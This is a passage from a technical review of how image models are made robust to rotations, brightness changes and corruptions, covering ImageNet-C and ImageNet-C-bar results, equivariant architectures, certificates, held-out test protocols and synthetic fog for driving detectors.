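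In all three versions, predictions were less stable for the rarer classes. Showing the rare examples more often helped, but a large gap remained because repeating the same five pictures adds no new rotations. Zhou and colleagues transformed each training picture only once, so these results apply when variation comes from the collected data alone. When they applied new random transformations throughout training, average accuracy over the classes rose from 39.5% to 53.6% for stroke thickness and from 42.2% to 44.2% for background brightness.

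Changes in rotation and brightness are easy to apply to every class. For changes that are harder to program, Zhou and colleagues trained a generative network to learn them from the whole data set and apply them to the rare classes. On German traffic signs, this raised average per-class accuracy from 64.5% to 75.2% with one training method. Applying the same network to every class gave only 66.2%, probably because its imperfect images reduced accuracy on classes that already had enough real ones.

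In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) ran a stricter test. They trained networks on nine digits at eight rotations and on the tenth digit at all of those rotations except upright. Three common types of network, including a vision transformer, did much worse on the missing upright digit than on ordinary test images, even after very long training. Accuracy on the missing pose improved when the training angles were more closely spaced.

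Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of very wide networks. In effect, such a network classifies an image by its similarity to training images. An upright 5 may look more like an upright 6 than like a 5 turned by 45°, and training on rotated examples of other digits does not correct this. Similarity is enough to classify the image correctly if the nearest training angle is only a few degrees away. A developer should therefore apply each suitable transformation to every class and report invariance for each class separately.

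### Penalising changes directly

Training can also penalise a model for changing its answer when an image is altered, as AugMix does. Dimnaku, Abu-Mostafa and Kavranoglu (2025), in *Generative Hints*, applied such a penalty to artificial images. They trained a generative network on the labelled photographs, altered the unlabelled images it produced with small shifts, rotations, crops or lighting changes, and penalised any difference between the model's predictions for the original and altered images.

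On pictures of 196 kinds of car, a vision transformer trained with ordinary augmentation had an average divergence of 0.71 between the two predictions. For comparison, a two-class model has a divergence of about 0.70 when its probability for one class falls from 0.90 to 0.38. The penalty cut the average to 0.00004, but accuracy rose only from 90.2% to 90.8%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the penalty reduced the prediction error by an average of 1.3% compared with augmentation alone, though the error for "no finding" rose slightly.

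Augmentation had clearly left the model sensitive to changes it was supposed to ignore. The near-zero figure after the penalty is harder to interpret. The penalty applies only to generated images, so a network could satisfy it by giving all of them nearly the same answer, much as an untrained network would. A better test would measure both stability and accuracy on real images not used in training.

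### Networks with built-in equivariance

A developer can design each layer of a network so that rotating its input rotates its output, instead of training the network to handle rotation. Averaging or taking the maximum over positions and orientations in a final step then makes the class prediction invariant. This works for new images because the invariance is built into the layers rather than learned from the training data. The design is most useful when the transformation is exact, such as quarter-turns of microscope images, and when unfamiliar inputs are likely.

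An invariant architecture guarantees invariance only to the transformation it was designed for. The AFC network, designed for cyclic shifts, gives the same output when a column of pixels leaves one side of the image and reappears on the other. When a real camera moves, a new column enters instead. Shifman and Weiss found that for 2.7% of photographs, at least one such one-pixel shift changed AFC's predicted class. Rotations other than quarter-turns cause a similar problem because they require interpolation. Kvinge and colleagues found that equivariance weakened from layer to layer in a network designed for 45° rotations, and they suspect that interpolation errors had accumulated.

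Built-in equivariance also takes more design work, and each new transformation needs its own design. It does not protect against changes, such as fog, that have no simple rule to build into every layer. In experiments by Geiping and colleagues, ordinary networks trained with random flips beat flip-invariant ones when there were few labels.

Evidence about large models comes mainly from physics. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how colliding objects move, with and without built-in equivariance to shifts, rotations and reflections. With limited data, the equivariant model did better, but augmentation closed the gap when the ordinary model was trained for enough passes over the data. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model was more accurate at every computing budget tested, from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$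 arithmetic operations.

Those budgets count theoretical operations, and models with the same count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time, partly because the equivariant model used the graphics processors less efficiently. A developer with a fixed budget in processor hours might therefore see less benefit from equivariance. Brehmer and colleagues also note that recent prominent models of protein structure used ordinary architectures with augmentation, after their developers found no benefit from equivariance.

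*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) gives stronger support for built-in equivariance. In networks that predict the forces between atoms, error fell faster with added computing in more equivariant designs. The non-equivariant models needed augmentation to avoid overfitting. Atoms and colliding objects obey the same laws in every orientation, but street scenes do not, so neither result shows that a large pedestrian detector would benefit.

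### Averaging predictions at run time

A developer can also leave the network unchanged, run it on several transformed versions of each input, and average the outputs. For the four quarter-turns, this gives exact invariance on any image, even one unlike the training data, because rotating the input only changes the order of the same four outputs. If the model outputs outlines, the program rotates each one back before averaging.

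Lyle and colleagues proved that such averaging never increases the expected loss if the loss is convex and the data has no preferred orientation. They recommend averaging at run time even for networks trained with augmentation. When they also used exact averaging during training, their network overfitted. In another experiment, with random rotations, the network came to depend on averaging and did worse and worse on single images.

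Computation grows in proportion to the number of versions. Averaging over four rotations turns a ten-second brain segmentation into one of about forty seconds, which a radiotherapy department can easily accept. If a car's computer takes 20 ms per pass and runs the four passes in turn, the car travels 0.8 m at 50 km/h during the extra 60 ms. Running the passes in parallel would avoid much of the delay but need more hardware.

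Averaging confidences across rotations can remove misses or add them. With a threshold of 0.5, confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.75, so the detector finds the pedestrian at all four rotations instead of three. Confidences of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 average 0.3, so it misses the pedestrian at all four rotations instead of three.

Averaging predictions over a limited range of angles does not give exact invariance. Suppose the program averages over tilts from −5° to 5°. If the camera tilts by 3°, the average covers tilts from −2° to 8° relative to the original view. The two ranges share only 7 of their 10 degrees, so the averaged prediction can still change, although usually less than a single prediction would.

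### Why random sampling does not bound the worst case

Suppose a detector fails on one image when it is rotated to an angle within a particular 1° band, and training draws angles evenly from −30° to 30°. Each draw has a 1-in-60 chance of landing in the band. Over 100 passes through the data, the chance that training never includes a failing angle for that image is 19%. If the failure also requires a brightness in one particular twentieth of its range, the chance of never including the failing combination rises to 92%.

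Even if training includes a transformation that the model handles badly, one bad result among 100 changes the average loss only slightly. Drawing several versions of each image and training on the one with the highest loss can give such cases more weight, but it can still miss a narrow range of transformations where the model fails.

A test on a regular grid is more thorough. Checking 61 angles at 11 brightness levels takes 671 passes per image, or under four hours for 1,000 images at 20 ms per pass. The worst result on the grid can overstate the model's robustness but not understate it, since a worse setting may lie between two grid points. Whole-pixel shifts have no settings in between, so testing every permitted shift finds the true worst case for that image.

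### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a model's answer for one image stays the same under every change in a stated range. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy over the test images, while a grid test gives an upper bound.

Invariance to brightness is one of the easier kinds to prove. Consider a model that computes $2x_1 - 1.5x_2 + c$ from two pixels and reports a pedestrian if the result is positive. For one image the result is 0.2. Adding the same amount, between −0.1 and 0.1, to both pixels changes the result by at most 0.05, so it stays positive and the proof succeeds. If each pixel could change separately within that range, the result could fall by 0.35 and the proof would fail. For a deep network, a program calculates the range of values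 that each unit can take, layer by layer. These calculated ranges tend to become too wide, so the proof may fail even when the model would never change its answer.

Rotation is harder to check because moving an edge by one pixel can turn a black pixel white. The program divides the range of angles into short intervals. For each interval, it calculates limits on every pixel's value, accounting for interpolation, and passes those limits through the network. Shorter intervals give tighter limits but require more computation.

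The digit classifier in the study by Tramèr and colleagues, described earlier, has a certified accuracy of 87% when each pixel can change by up to 0.4. The proof covers any combination of these changes, including adding or subtracting the same amount across the whole image. It doesn't cover rotation, which can change pixels near an edge by much more. It also doesn't show that the answer should stay the same, since some changes within that range turn one digit into another.

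Shifman and Weiss offer a guarantee of invariance to shifts that works with any classifier and needs no retraining. Their program scores every possible crop of an image using only the crop's pixels, and sends the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. If a shifted image still contains that crop and no new crop scores higher, the classifier receives exactly the same input.

The probability of this is simple to work out if the highest score is equally likely to fall on any crop. Suppose that there are $m$ crop positions along each side of the image and that the shift is at most $d$ pixels in each direction. All the shifted images share a square of $m-2d$ positions per side, and together they cover a square of $m+2d$. The answer cannot change if the best crop in the larger square lies in the smaller one, which has probability

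$$\left(\frac{m-2d}{m+2d}\right)^2.$$

With $m = 85$, this gives 91% for shifts of up to one pixel and 42% for up to nine, matching the published bounds. DINOv2's measured consistency was higher, at 98.7% and 89.9%, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The guarantee is an average over images, not a certificate for each one. It also covers only the consistency of the answer, so a classifier that misses a pedestrian in the selected crop will miss the same pedestrian after the shift.

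A certificate's usefulness also depends on how well the formula describes the real change. Adding a constant to every pixel is a poor model of dusk, when a camera also records more noise and may lengthen its exposure, which blurs moving people. A proof for the formula does not cover those effects.

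## Testing on corruptions left out of training

Grid tests and certificates cover changes that the developer listed in advance. A detector in use will also encounter degradations that nobody listed, and the usual way to estimate its performance on them is to test it on corruptions kept out of training. This test is informative only if those corruptions differ from the training images, and on a popular benchmark they may not, even when everyone has followed the rules.

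### How ImageNet-C scores a classifier

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by degrading ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways:

- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse)
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- digital changes (contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation and JPEG compression)

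Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error compares the classifier with AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. This invented example uses two:

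| | Classifier's errors at severities 1 to 5 | Sum | AlexNet's sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 22, 25, 29, 34, 40% | 150 | 300 | 50% |
| Fog | 35, 42, 50, 58, 75% | 260 | 400 | 65% |

The mCE is 57.5%, although the classifier gets only 41% of the images wrong. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives more weight to corruptions that AlexNet handles well. For example, cutting the error by 10 percentage points at every severity lowers the CE by 16.7 points for brightness but only 12.5 for fog.

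A lower mCE may simply reflect better accuracy on clean photographs. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but its clean error is also far below AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on that measure, so its error rises slightly more under corruption than AlexNet's does.

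Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions but allow other distortions. They also supply four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. This rule is weak because it identifies corruptions by name, and two operations with different names can produce nearly the same picture.

### Measuring how closely training resembles the test

AugMix does not include blur among its operations, but it blends several altered copies of an image, and a blend of shifted copies looks blurred. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this kind of blending with one type of operation at a time. Networks trained on blends of geometrically altered copies did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, but blends of colour changes gave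 no improvement.

To see whether such resemblances explain benchmark scores in general, they devised a distance between an augmentation and a corruption:

1. Take a network trained with standard augmentation only. For a transformation $t$, record how much it changes the values in the network's last hidden layer, averaged over 100 images. Call the result $f(t)$.
2. Average $f(c)$ over 100 random draws of the corruption $c$. This gives one point that represents the corruption.
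3. Compute $f(a)$ for 100,000 random draws of the augmentation $a$, and keep the distance from the closest draw to that point.

With $A$ as the set of draws from the augmentation $p_a$, and $p_c$ as the corruption, the minimal sample distance is

$$d(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c} f(c) \big\| .$$

The minimum counts only the draw closest to the corruption. Suppose the features were a single number and the corruption sat at 10. An augmentation with 99 draws at 0 and one at 9 would have a distance of 1, while one with every draw at 5 would have a distance of 5. Comparing averages would reverse the ranking. To justify the minimum, Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise. Error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero, so a few similar examples were enough.

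They then took nine basic operations, trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets, and tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, the small-photograph version of the benchmark. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that ranking the networks by distance gives the same order as ranking them by error. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies a lot between ordinary photographs.

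If a network scores well because the test corruptions resemble its training images, its advantage should shrink on corruptions that resemble them less. To create ImageNet-C-bar, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C, including sparkles and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. They matched the difficulty of the two sets for a network with standard augmentation, and settled on the selection method before seeing how other augmentations performed. The table gives ordinary error rates for ResNet-50.

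| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

DeepAugment, which distorts an image's representation inside another network, used different training settings, so its results in the last row are not strictly comparable with the others. Patch Gaussian and AugMix make a more informative comparison. A developer choosing between them on ImageNet-C would have seen a tie, but AugMix kept more than half of its advantage on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian kept an eighth.

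The scores of five networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points on the new set, so the new set is not simply harder. But its average also depends heavily on two of its ten corruptions. Without those two, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would score 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for standard training.

The distance measure is also imperfect. It placed one of the new noise corruptions far from impulse noise, although Mintun and colleagues consider the two conceptually similar. Training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks also gave a higher error rate on the new set (55.8%) than on ImageNet-C (52.4%), even though such pictures don't look like any corruption in ImageNet-C. Resemblance is therefore a strong predictor of performance but doesn't fully explain it.

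A good benchmark score can thus mean that the test happened to resemble the training. Augmentation can still be useful, since every augmentation in the experiment beat standard training on the new corruptions. Adding operations unlike the test corruptions also reduced accuracy only slightly, as long as the training list still included a similar one. A broad list is a good choice because it is more likely to include something close to the degradation that occurs in use, but it gives no assurance about degradations unlike anything on the list.

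### Why noise training can hurt in fog

Training on one kind of corruption can also make a network worse at handling others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues showed this with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). They removed brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because both are in the benchmark. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

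| Test corruption | Standard training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 86% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 88% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 83% | 86% |

Noise training raised average accuracy by 6 points but barely changed the mean corruption error (mCE), which fell from 100% to 98% with the standard network as the baseline. The mCE changed little because it divides the error on each corruption by the standard network's error, which is low in fog. Noise training raised the fog error from 10% to 28%, a corruption error of 280%, and this offset much of the gain on noise.

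Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. An image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine details, such as edges and grain. Most of the energy in natural photographs is in the low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies and so obscures the fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely on the low frequencies instead, which fog and contrast changes alter.

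To check this, the researchers added wave patterns of a fixed strength to images, one at a time, and measured the error. The standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. Filtering out high frequencies before images reached the network produced a similar trade-off. It raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 74% but lowered accuracy in fog from 90% to 82%. On ImageNet, noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% but lowered it in fog from 57% to 47%.

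Training on low-frequency noise can make a network less accurate in fog, even though fog also mainly affects low frequencies. When Yin and colleagues trained with noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency, accuracy fell from 74% to 46% in the densest fog and from 96% to 91% in the lightest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not the low frequencies, which contain most of the picture. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random low-frequency changes destroy the normal statistics of a photograph. The frequency account is therefore useful as a warning about noise training, but not as a guide to preparing a network for fog.

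*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that AugMix protects against some middle and high frequencies, and that adding wave patterns to the training images greatly reduces errors at all frequencies. But the test images contained the same kind of wave patterns. Given Mintun's result, a gain on such a test is expected, and it is weak evidence of robustness to real fog.

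Yin and colleagues also trained on all the corruptions they could generate except one, then tested on the one left out. Compared with standard training, this raised accuracy from 68% to 93% on shot noise and from 73% to 94% on Gaussian blur, but only from 90% to 91% in fog. When shot noise was left out, the training set still included closely related corruptions, such as speckle noise. Leaving out a single corruption is therefore an easy test when similar ones remain in the training set.

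### New evidence from 2026

A recent training method shows the same gap between familiar and dissimilar corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) modifies the first layer of a network early in training. It keeps the half of the layer's filters whose outputs change least when the image is corrupted, and replaces the other half with rearranged copies, such as mirrored versions, of the filters it kept. Training then continues normally, and the finished network runs at its usual speed. The table gives mCE, so lower is better.

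| Training | ImageNet-C, before and after | ImageNet-C-bar, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 → 67.7 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |

The improvement is 2.6 to 5.0 points on ImageNet-C and at most 1.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar, where two of the four results got slightly worse. Accuracy on clean photographs also fell by 1.2 to 1.4 points. A larger ConvNeXt network gained about 3 points on both benchmarks, so the method's benefit isn't always confined to the older one, ImageNet-C.

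The top and bottom rows are more encouraging: the modern recipe, which combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation, cut ResNet-50's mCE by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C and 13.3 on ImageNet-C-bar with no change of architecture. This supports broad augmentation under distribution shift, although the comparison can't separate the effect of augmentation from that of the rest of the recipe.

In *The RoboSense Challenge*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026) report on a 2025 robot-perception competition with 143 registered teams. They, too, conclude that changes in how teams trained their models often brought larger gains than minor changes to the architecture. In one track, where teams had to detect objects with lidar sensors mounted in unfamiliar positions, one team raised its mAP from 0.605 to 0.743 without changing the architecture.

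That example is weaker evidence for augmentation than it seems. Merging several consecutive lidar sweeps into one denser point cloud accounted for 0.124 of the gain, and mixing sensor positions in the training data accounted for the other 0.014. The winning team, which scored 0.784, used a new way of encoding the points and combined two detectors.

Another track offers better support for augmentation, but only for augmentation matched to a known change. Detectors trained on lidar from cars had to work on drones and four-legged robots. One team raised its average precision for detecting cars by 14.5 points by adding random forward and sideways tilts during training. The team chose those tilts to imitate the new platforms, so the result is not evidence of robustness to unknown changes.

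*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), a road-camera dataset released in May 2026, contains 10 clean driving clips and 600 degraded versions of them. The degraded versions cover 12 corruptions at five severities, grouped into weather, optical and sensor faults. Each is aligned pixel for pixel with its clean original, so a developer can see how a given amount of glare or defocus changes a detector's output.

All 600 degraded clips show the same ten scenes of about four seconds each, filmed on two days in Michigan, so the data set is less varied than its clip count suggests. The clips have no boxes or outlines marking objects, so a developer can use them to check whether a detector's output changed but not whether it was right. Aher adapted the corruptions from ImageNet-C's. The suggested development and test halves contain the same corruption types, so a developer who wants to test on held-out types has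 to divide the clips again.

DRIVE-C also assigns each clip a sensor-health score, calculated from the type and severity of the corruption. A system that could estimate this score from the image could slow the car when its camera degrades. A baseline network's estimates correlated only weakly with the true scores (0.339). The correlation was high for underexposure (0.77) but slightly negative for sensor noise (−0.16).

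### A protocol for held-out tests

The developer first groups the degradations in the operational design domain into families by their effect on the image. Four families might be grain, blur, haze with exposure faults, and obstructions such as mud on the lens. A degradation's name can be misleading. For example, Mintun and colleagues found that frosted-glass blur behaved more like noise than blur with the augmentations they examined, probably because it shuffles pixels. The minimal sample distance can help check the grouping, and so can viewing samples from the augmentation program beside the test images.

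Next, for each of the four families, the developer trains a model on the other three and tests it on the one left out. The four scores estimate how well the training method handles a kind of degradation absent from training. They don't measure the robustness of the product, which should normally be trained on all four. To test the product, the developer sets aside at least one further family from the start and uses it for neither training nor tuning.

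Degradations also occur together, and Kong and colleagues call for tests that combine them. Twelve corruptions at five severities make 60 single conditions and 1,650 pairs. With 1,000 images per pair and 20 ms per pass, testing every pair takes about nine hours, so there is little reason to skip them. The program should apply each pair in the order the effects physically occur, with fog before water on the lens, and sensor noise before compression.

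The report of results should give the worst condition as well as the average. In this invented example, the numbers are pedestrian recall:

| | Noise | Blur | Fog | Noise and blur | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Detector B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Detector B performs best on average and on each corruption applied alone, but it misses 43% of pedestrians at night, when noise and motion blur often occur together. The worst of many results is partly due to chance, so the developer should retest the worst few conditions on new images.

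Calibration needs its own figure, because a detector that fails with low confidence is less dangerous than one that fails with high confidence. A common measure sorts detections into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big| .$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose that in heavy noise a detector reports 200 objects with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 140 are real, and 100 objects with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 55 are real. The gaps between average confidence and the fraction of real objects are 0.20 and 0.05, and their weighted average is 0.15. The detector gives no confidence value for a pedestrian it misses, so this figure must be reported with recall.

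The last kind of test data is recordings with natural degradation, which simulated corruptions can't replace. The method of Yang and colleagues raised the average IoU of Mask2Former, a network that outlines objects, from 0.408 to 0.471 on artificially corrupted street scenes. On real footage of fog, night, rain and snow, it lowered the network's average IoU slightly, from 0.471 to 0.469. Mintun and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed on whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to real ones, and suggest that it does when the two look alike.

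Useful recordings include footage from dirty or ageing cameras and scans that a hospital had to repeat because the patient moved. Repeated scans are especially valuable because an expert can outline the organs on the sharp scan and use that outline as a guide when labelling the blurred one. Without such a pair, the labels are least reliable for the images on which the model is most likely to fail.

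## Fog, glare, rain and snow in driving systems

Recordings of real bad weather are good for both training and testing, but developers have few of them. It is hard to plan a drive for dense fog, and when it comes there are fewer cars and pedestrians to film. Developers therefore use a physical formula, a driving simulator or a generative network to convert clear footage into bad-weather footage, and they keep the existing labels.

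### The standard fog model

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away before it reaches the camera. They also scatter daylight towards the camera, which adds a pale glow known as airlight. The usual model, Koschmieder's law, combines the two effects at each pixel $x$:

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

Here $J$ is the clear image, $I$ the foggy one, $A$ the airlight and $d$ the distance in metres. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog, and the attenuation $\beta$ sets how quickly $t$ falls with distance.

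Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a grey level of 60 and the wall just behind it has a level of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255. With airlight of 200 and an attenuation of 0.03 per metre, the camera records these levels:

| Distance | Transmission | Coat | Wall | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.00 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 169 | 178 | 9 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 193 | 195 | 2 |
| 150 m | 0.01 | 198 | 199 | 0.4 |

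Both surfaces receive the same airlight, so it cancels out of the difference between them, leaving a contrast of $40e^{-\beta d}$. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which transmission falls to 5%, which is about $3/\beta$, or 100 m in this example. The official definition of fog is visibility below 1 km.

### Faint signals and lost signals

A contrast of 2 grey levels may still be enough to detect a pedestrian. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, a pedestrian 100 m away covers roughly 100 pixels. If camera noise is independent in each pixel and has a standard deviation of 3 grey levels, averaging over those pixels reduces the noise to 0.3, so the contrast is nearly seven times the noise. A detector trained only on clear images may not have learned to respond to such a faint outline, but training on foggy copies of those images can teach it to.

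At 150 m, the pedestrian covers about 44 pixels, and the contrast and the averaged noise are both about 0.4. At 200 m, the contrast is 0.1 and the noise is 0.6. No training can recover a pedestrian from that image, because it no longer contains usable information about one. In practice, the limit is at a shorter distance, because real backgrounds are uneven and image compression removes faint detail.

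The fog formula alone doesn't reproduce this limit, because it multiplies everything in the clear image by $t$, including the camera's noise. At 100 m, the noise shrinks from 3 grey levels to 0.15, so before rounding, the pedestrian stands out from it as much as in clear weather. In real fog, the camera adds its noise after the fog has dimmed the light. An augmentation program should therefore add fresh noise after applying the fog and then round to whole grey levels. Otherwise the detector may learn to use a signal that a real camera wouldn't record in fog.

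Glare can erase contrast at any distance. If stray sunlight adds 180 grey levels to a coat at 60 and a wall at 100, they reach 240 and 280, but the camera records nothing above 255, so the contrast falls from 40 to 15. If the sunlight adds 200 levels, the camera records both surfaces as 255 and the contrast is zero. Darkening the saved image cannot restore the lost contrast, though a shorter exposure might have preserved it.

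The effects of rain and snow are harder to write as a formula. Drops on the lens distort and blur small parts of the view, wet roads reflect headlights, and settled snow covers lane markings. These effects depend on the layout of the scene, so developers often use simulators and generative networks to produce them.

### Fog made with the formula

In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) built Clear2Fog, a program that simulates fog, and measured how much its images help a detector. The fog formula needs a distance for every pixel, including the sky. A network that filled the gaps in lidar measurements placed the sky only 40 to 50 m away in one scene, which would make the sky look much too clear. They instead chose a network that estimates distance from the image alone. Its typical error within 120 m was about twice as large (3.9 m compared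 with 1.9 m), but it placed the sky kilometres away. At an attenuation of 0.03, an error of 4 m changes the transmission by only about 11%.

Clear2Fog makes the airlight a neutral grey, because fog droplets scatter all colours about equally, and keeps its brightness within a range taken from more than 2,000 photographs of real fog. In a blind comparison with Multifog KITTI, an older synthetic dataset, 22 people chose the Clear2Fog image as more realistic in 93% of 440 judgements.

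The main experiment used about 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of driving footage. Mohamed and Huang trained one detector on the clear images, one on synthetic fog with a fixed visibility of 150 m, and one on a mixture of synthetic fog with visibilities from 50 to 300 m. They tested all three on 1,140 images of real fog. Synthetic fog alone did not help, as the detector trained on clear images scored an mAP of 0.065, compared with 0.063 for the single fog density and 0.059 for the mixture.

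These scores are so low that fog is probably not the main difficulty. On synthetic fog made from Waymo footage, the fog-trained detectors scored about 0.32 at 150 m visibility. The real images came from another region and other cameras, and those differences may have outweighed any benefit of training on fog. The labels may also have done some harm, because every foggy image kept its original boxes, even around objects that were no longer visible. At 50 m visibility, for example, a contrast of 40 grey levels falls to 0.4 at a distance of 75 m.

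Next they pre-trained the network on the synthetic images, then trained it further on the real fog images, keeping some of those for testing. The table gives the mAP at two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the network's weights.

| Pre-training | Default learning rate | Ten times the default |
|---|---|---|
| None (real fog only) | 0.2553 | – |
| Clear2Fog, one density | 0.2450 | 0.2567 |
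| Clear2Fog, mixed densities | 0.2487 | 0.2610 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.2357 | 0.2670 |

Pre-training on synthetic fog hurt performance at the default learning rate. At the higher rate, it improved mAP by up to 0.0117 with the older data set and up to 0.0057 with Clear2Fog. Mohamed and Huang compared the learning rates on the test images, which favours the rate that scored best. The table also has no result for pre-training on clear driving images, so the gain could come entirely from seeing more labelled traffic rather than from the fog.

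They also tested their method on KITTI, a much smaller set of driving images, where it reached 0.2720 after fine-tuning. The older way of choosing airlight reached 0.2787 on the same images, a difference within the variation between runs. So the fog that people found far more realistic was no better for training, which bears on the earlier dispute over realism.

They also conclude that mixing fog densities reduces the amount of synthetic data needed by 25%, because three of four comparisons found no significant difference between three quarters of the mixed set and all of the single-density set. With three training runs per set, such a test can easily miss a real difference. Detectors also gained only about 19% to 30% from a tenfold increase in data, so removing the last quarter should reduce accuracy only slightly, whether or not the fog densities are mixed. In the fourth comparison, removing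 it lowered mAP by about 0.0085, and the two sets tied at full size.

### Learned weather and simple augmentation

A network can learn to add weather from pairs of images that show the same scene in different conditions. Real pairs are nearly impossible to collect because traffic never repeats exactly. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) made pairs in the driving simulator CARLA by replaying the same drive in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness. They trained a network on these pairs and used it to convert real clear-weather photographs to the other conditions. In some versions, they also passed the simulated images through a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to make them more realistic and to add snow.

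They compared this with simple augmentation, such as gamma changes, colour shifts, blur and overlays. All tests used ACDC, a collection of real driving scenes in several conditions. The table gives the mean IoU of a network that outlines objects and road surfaces. The combined set contains simple augmentation, learned weather and simulated weather.

| Added to clear training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
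|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.835 | 0.787 | 0.578 | 0.770 | 0.786 |
| Simple augmentation | 0.833 | 0.795 | 0.606 | 0.778 | 0.782 |
| Combined synthetic set | 0.834 | 0.790 | 0.605 | 0.779 | 0.817 |
| Real bad-weather images | 0.855 | 0.824 | 0.621 | 0.825 | 0.788 |

The combined set scored best overall among the synthetic options, but its lead over simple augmentation came almost entirely from clear weather. The two scored the same on average across the four difficult conditions, and each achieved about a quarter of the improvement that real images brought. They achieved about two thirds of that improvement at night and none of it in fog.

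The results for object detection were similar. In difficult conditions, simple augmentation reached an average precision of 0.333 and the best learned version 0.339, while real images reached 0.391. Both versions that included a diffusion model did worse than simple augmentation, and training on the simulator's images was worse still. A developer with a limited budget should therefore try simple augmentation first and spend the rest on recording and labelling real images of rain and snow.

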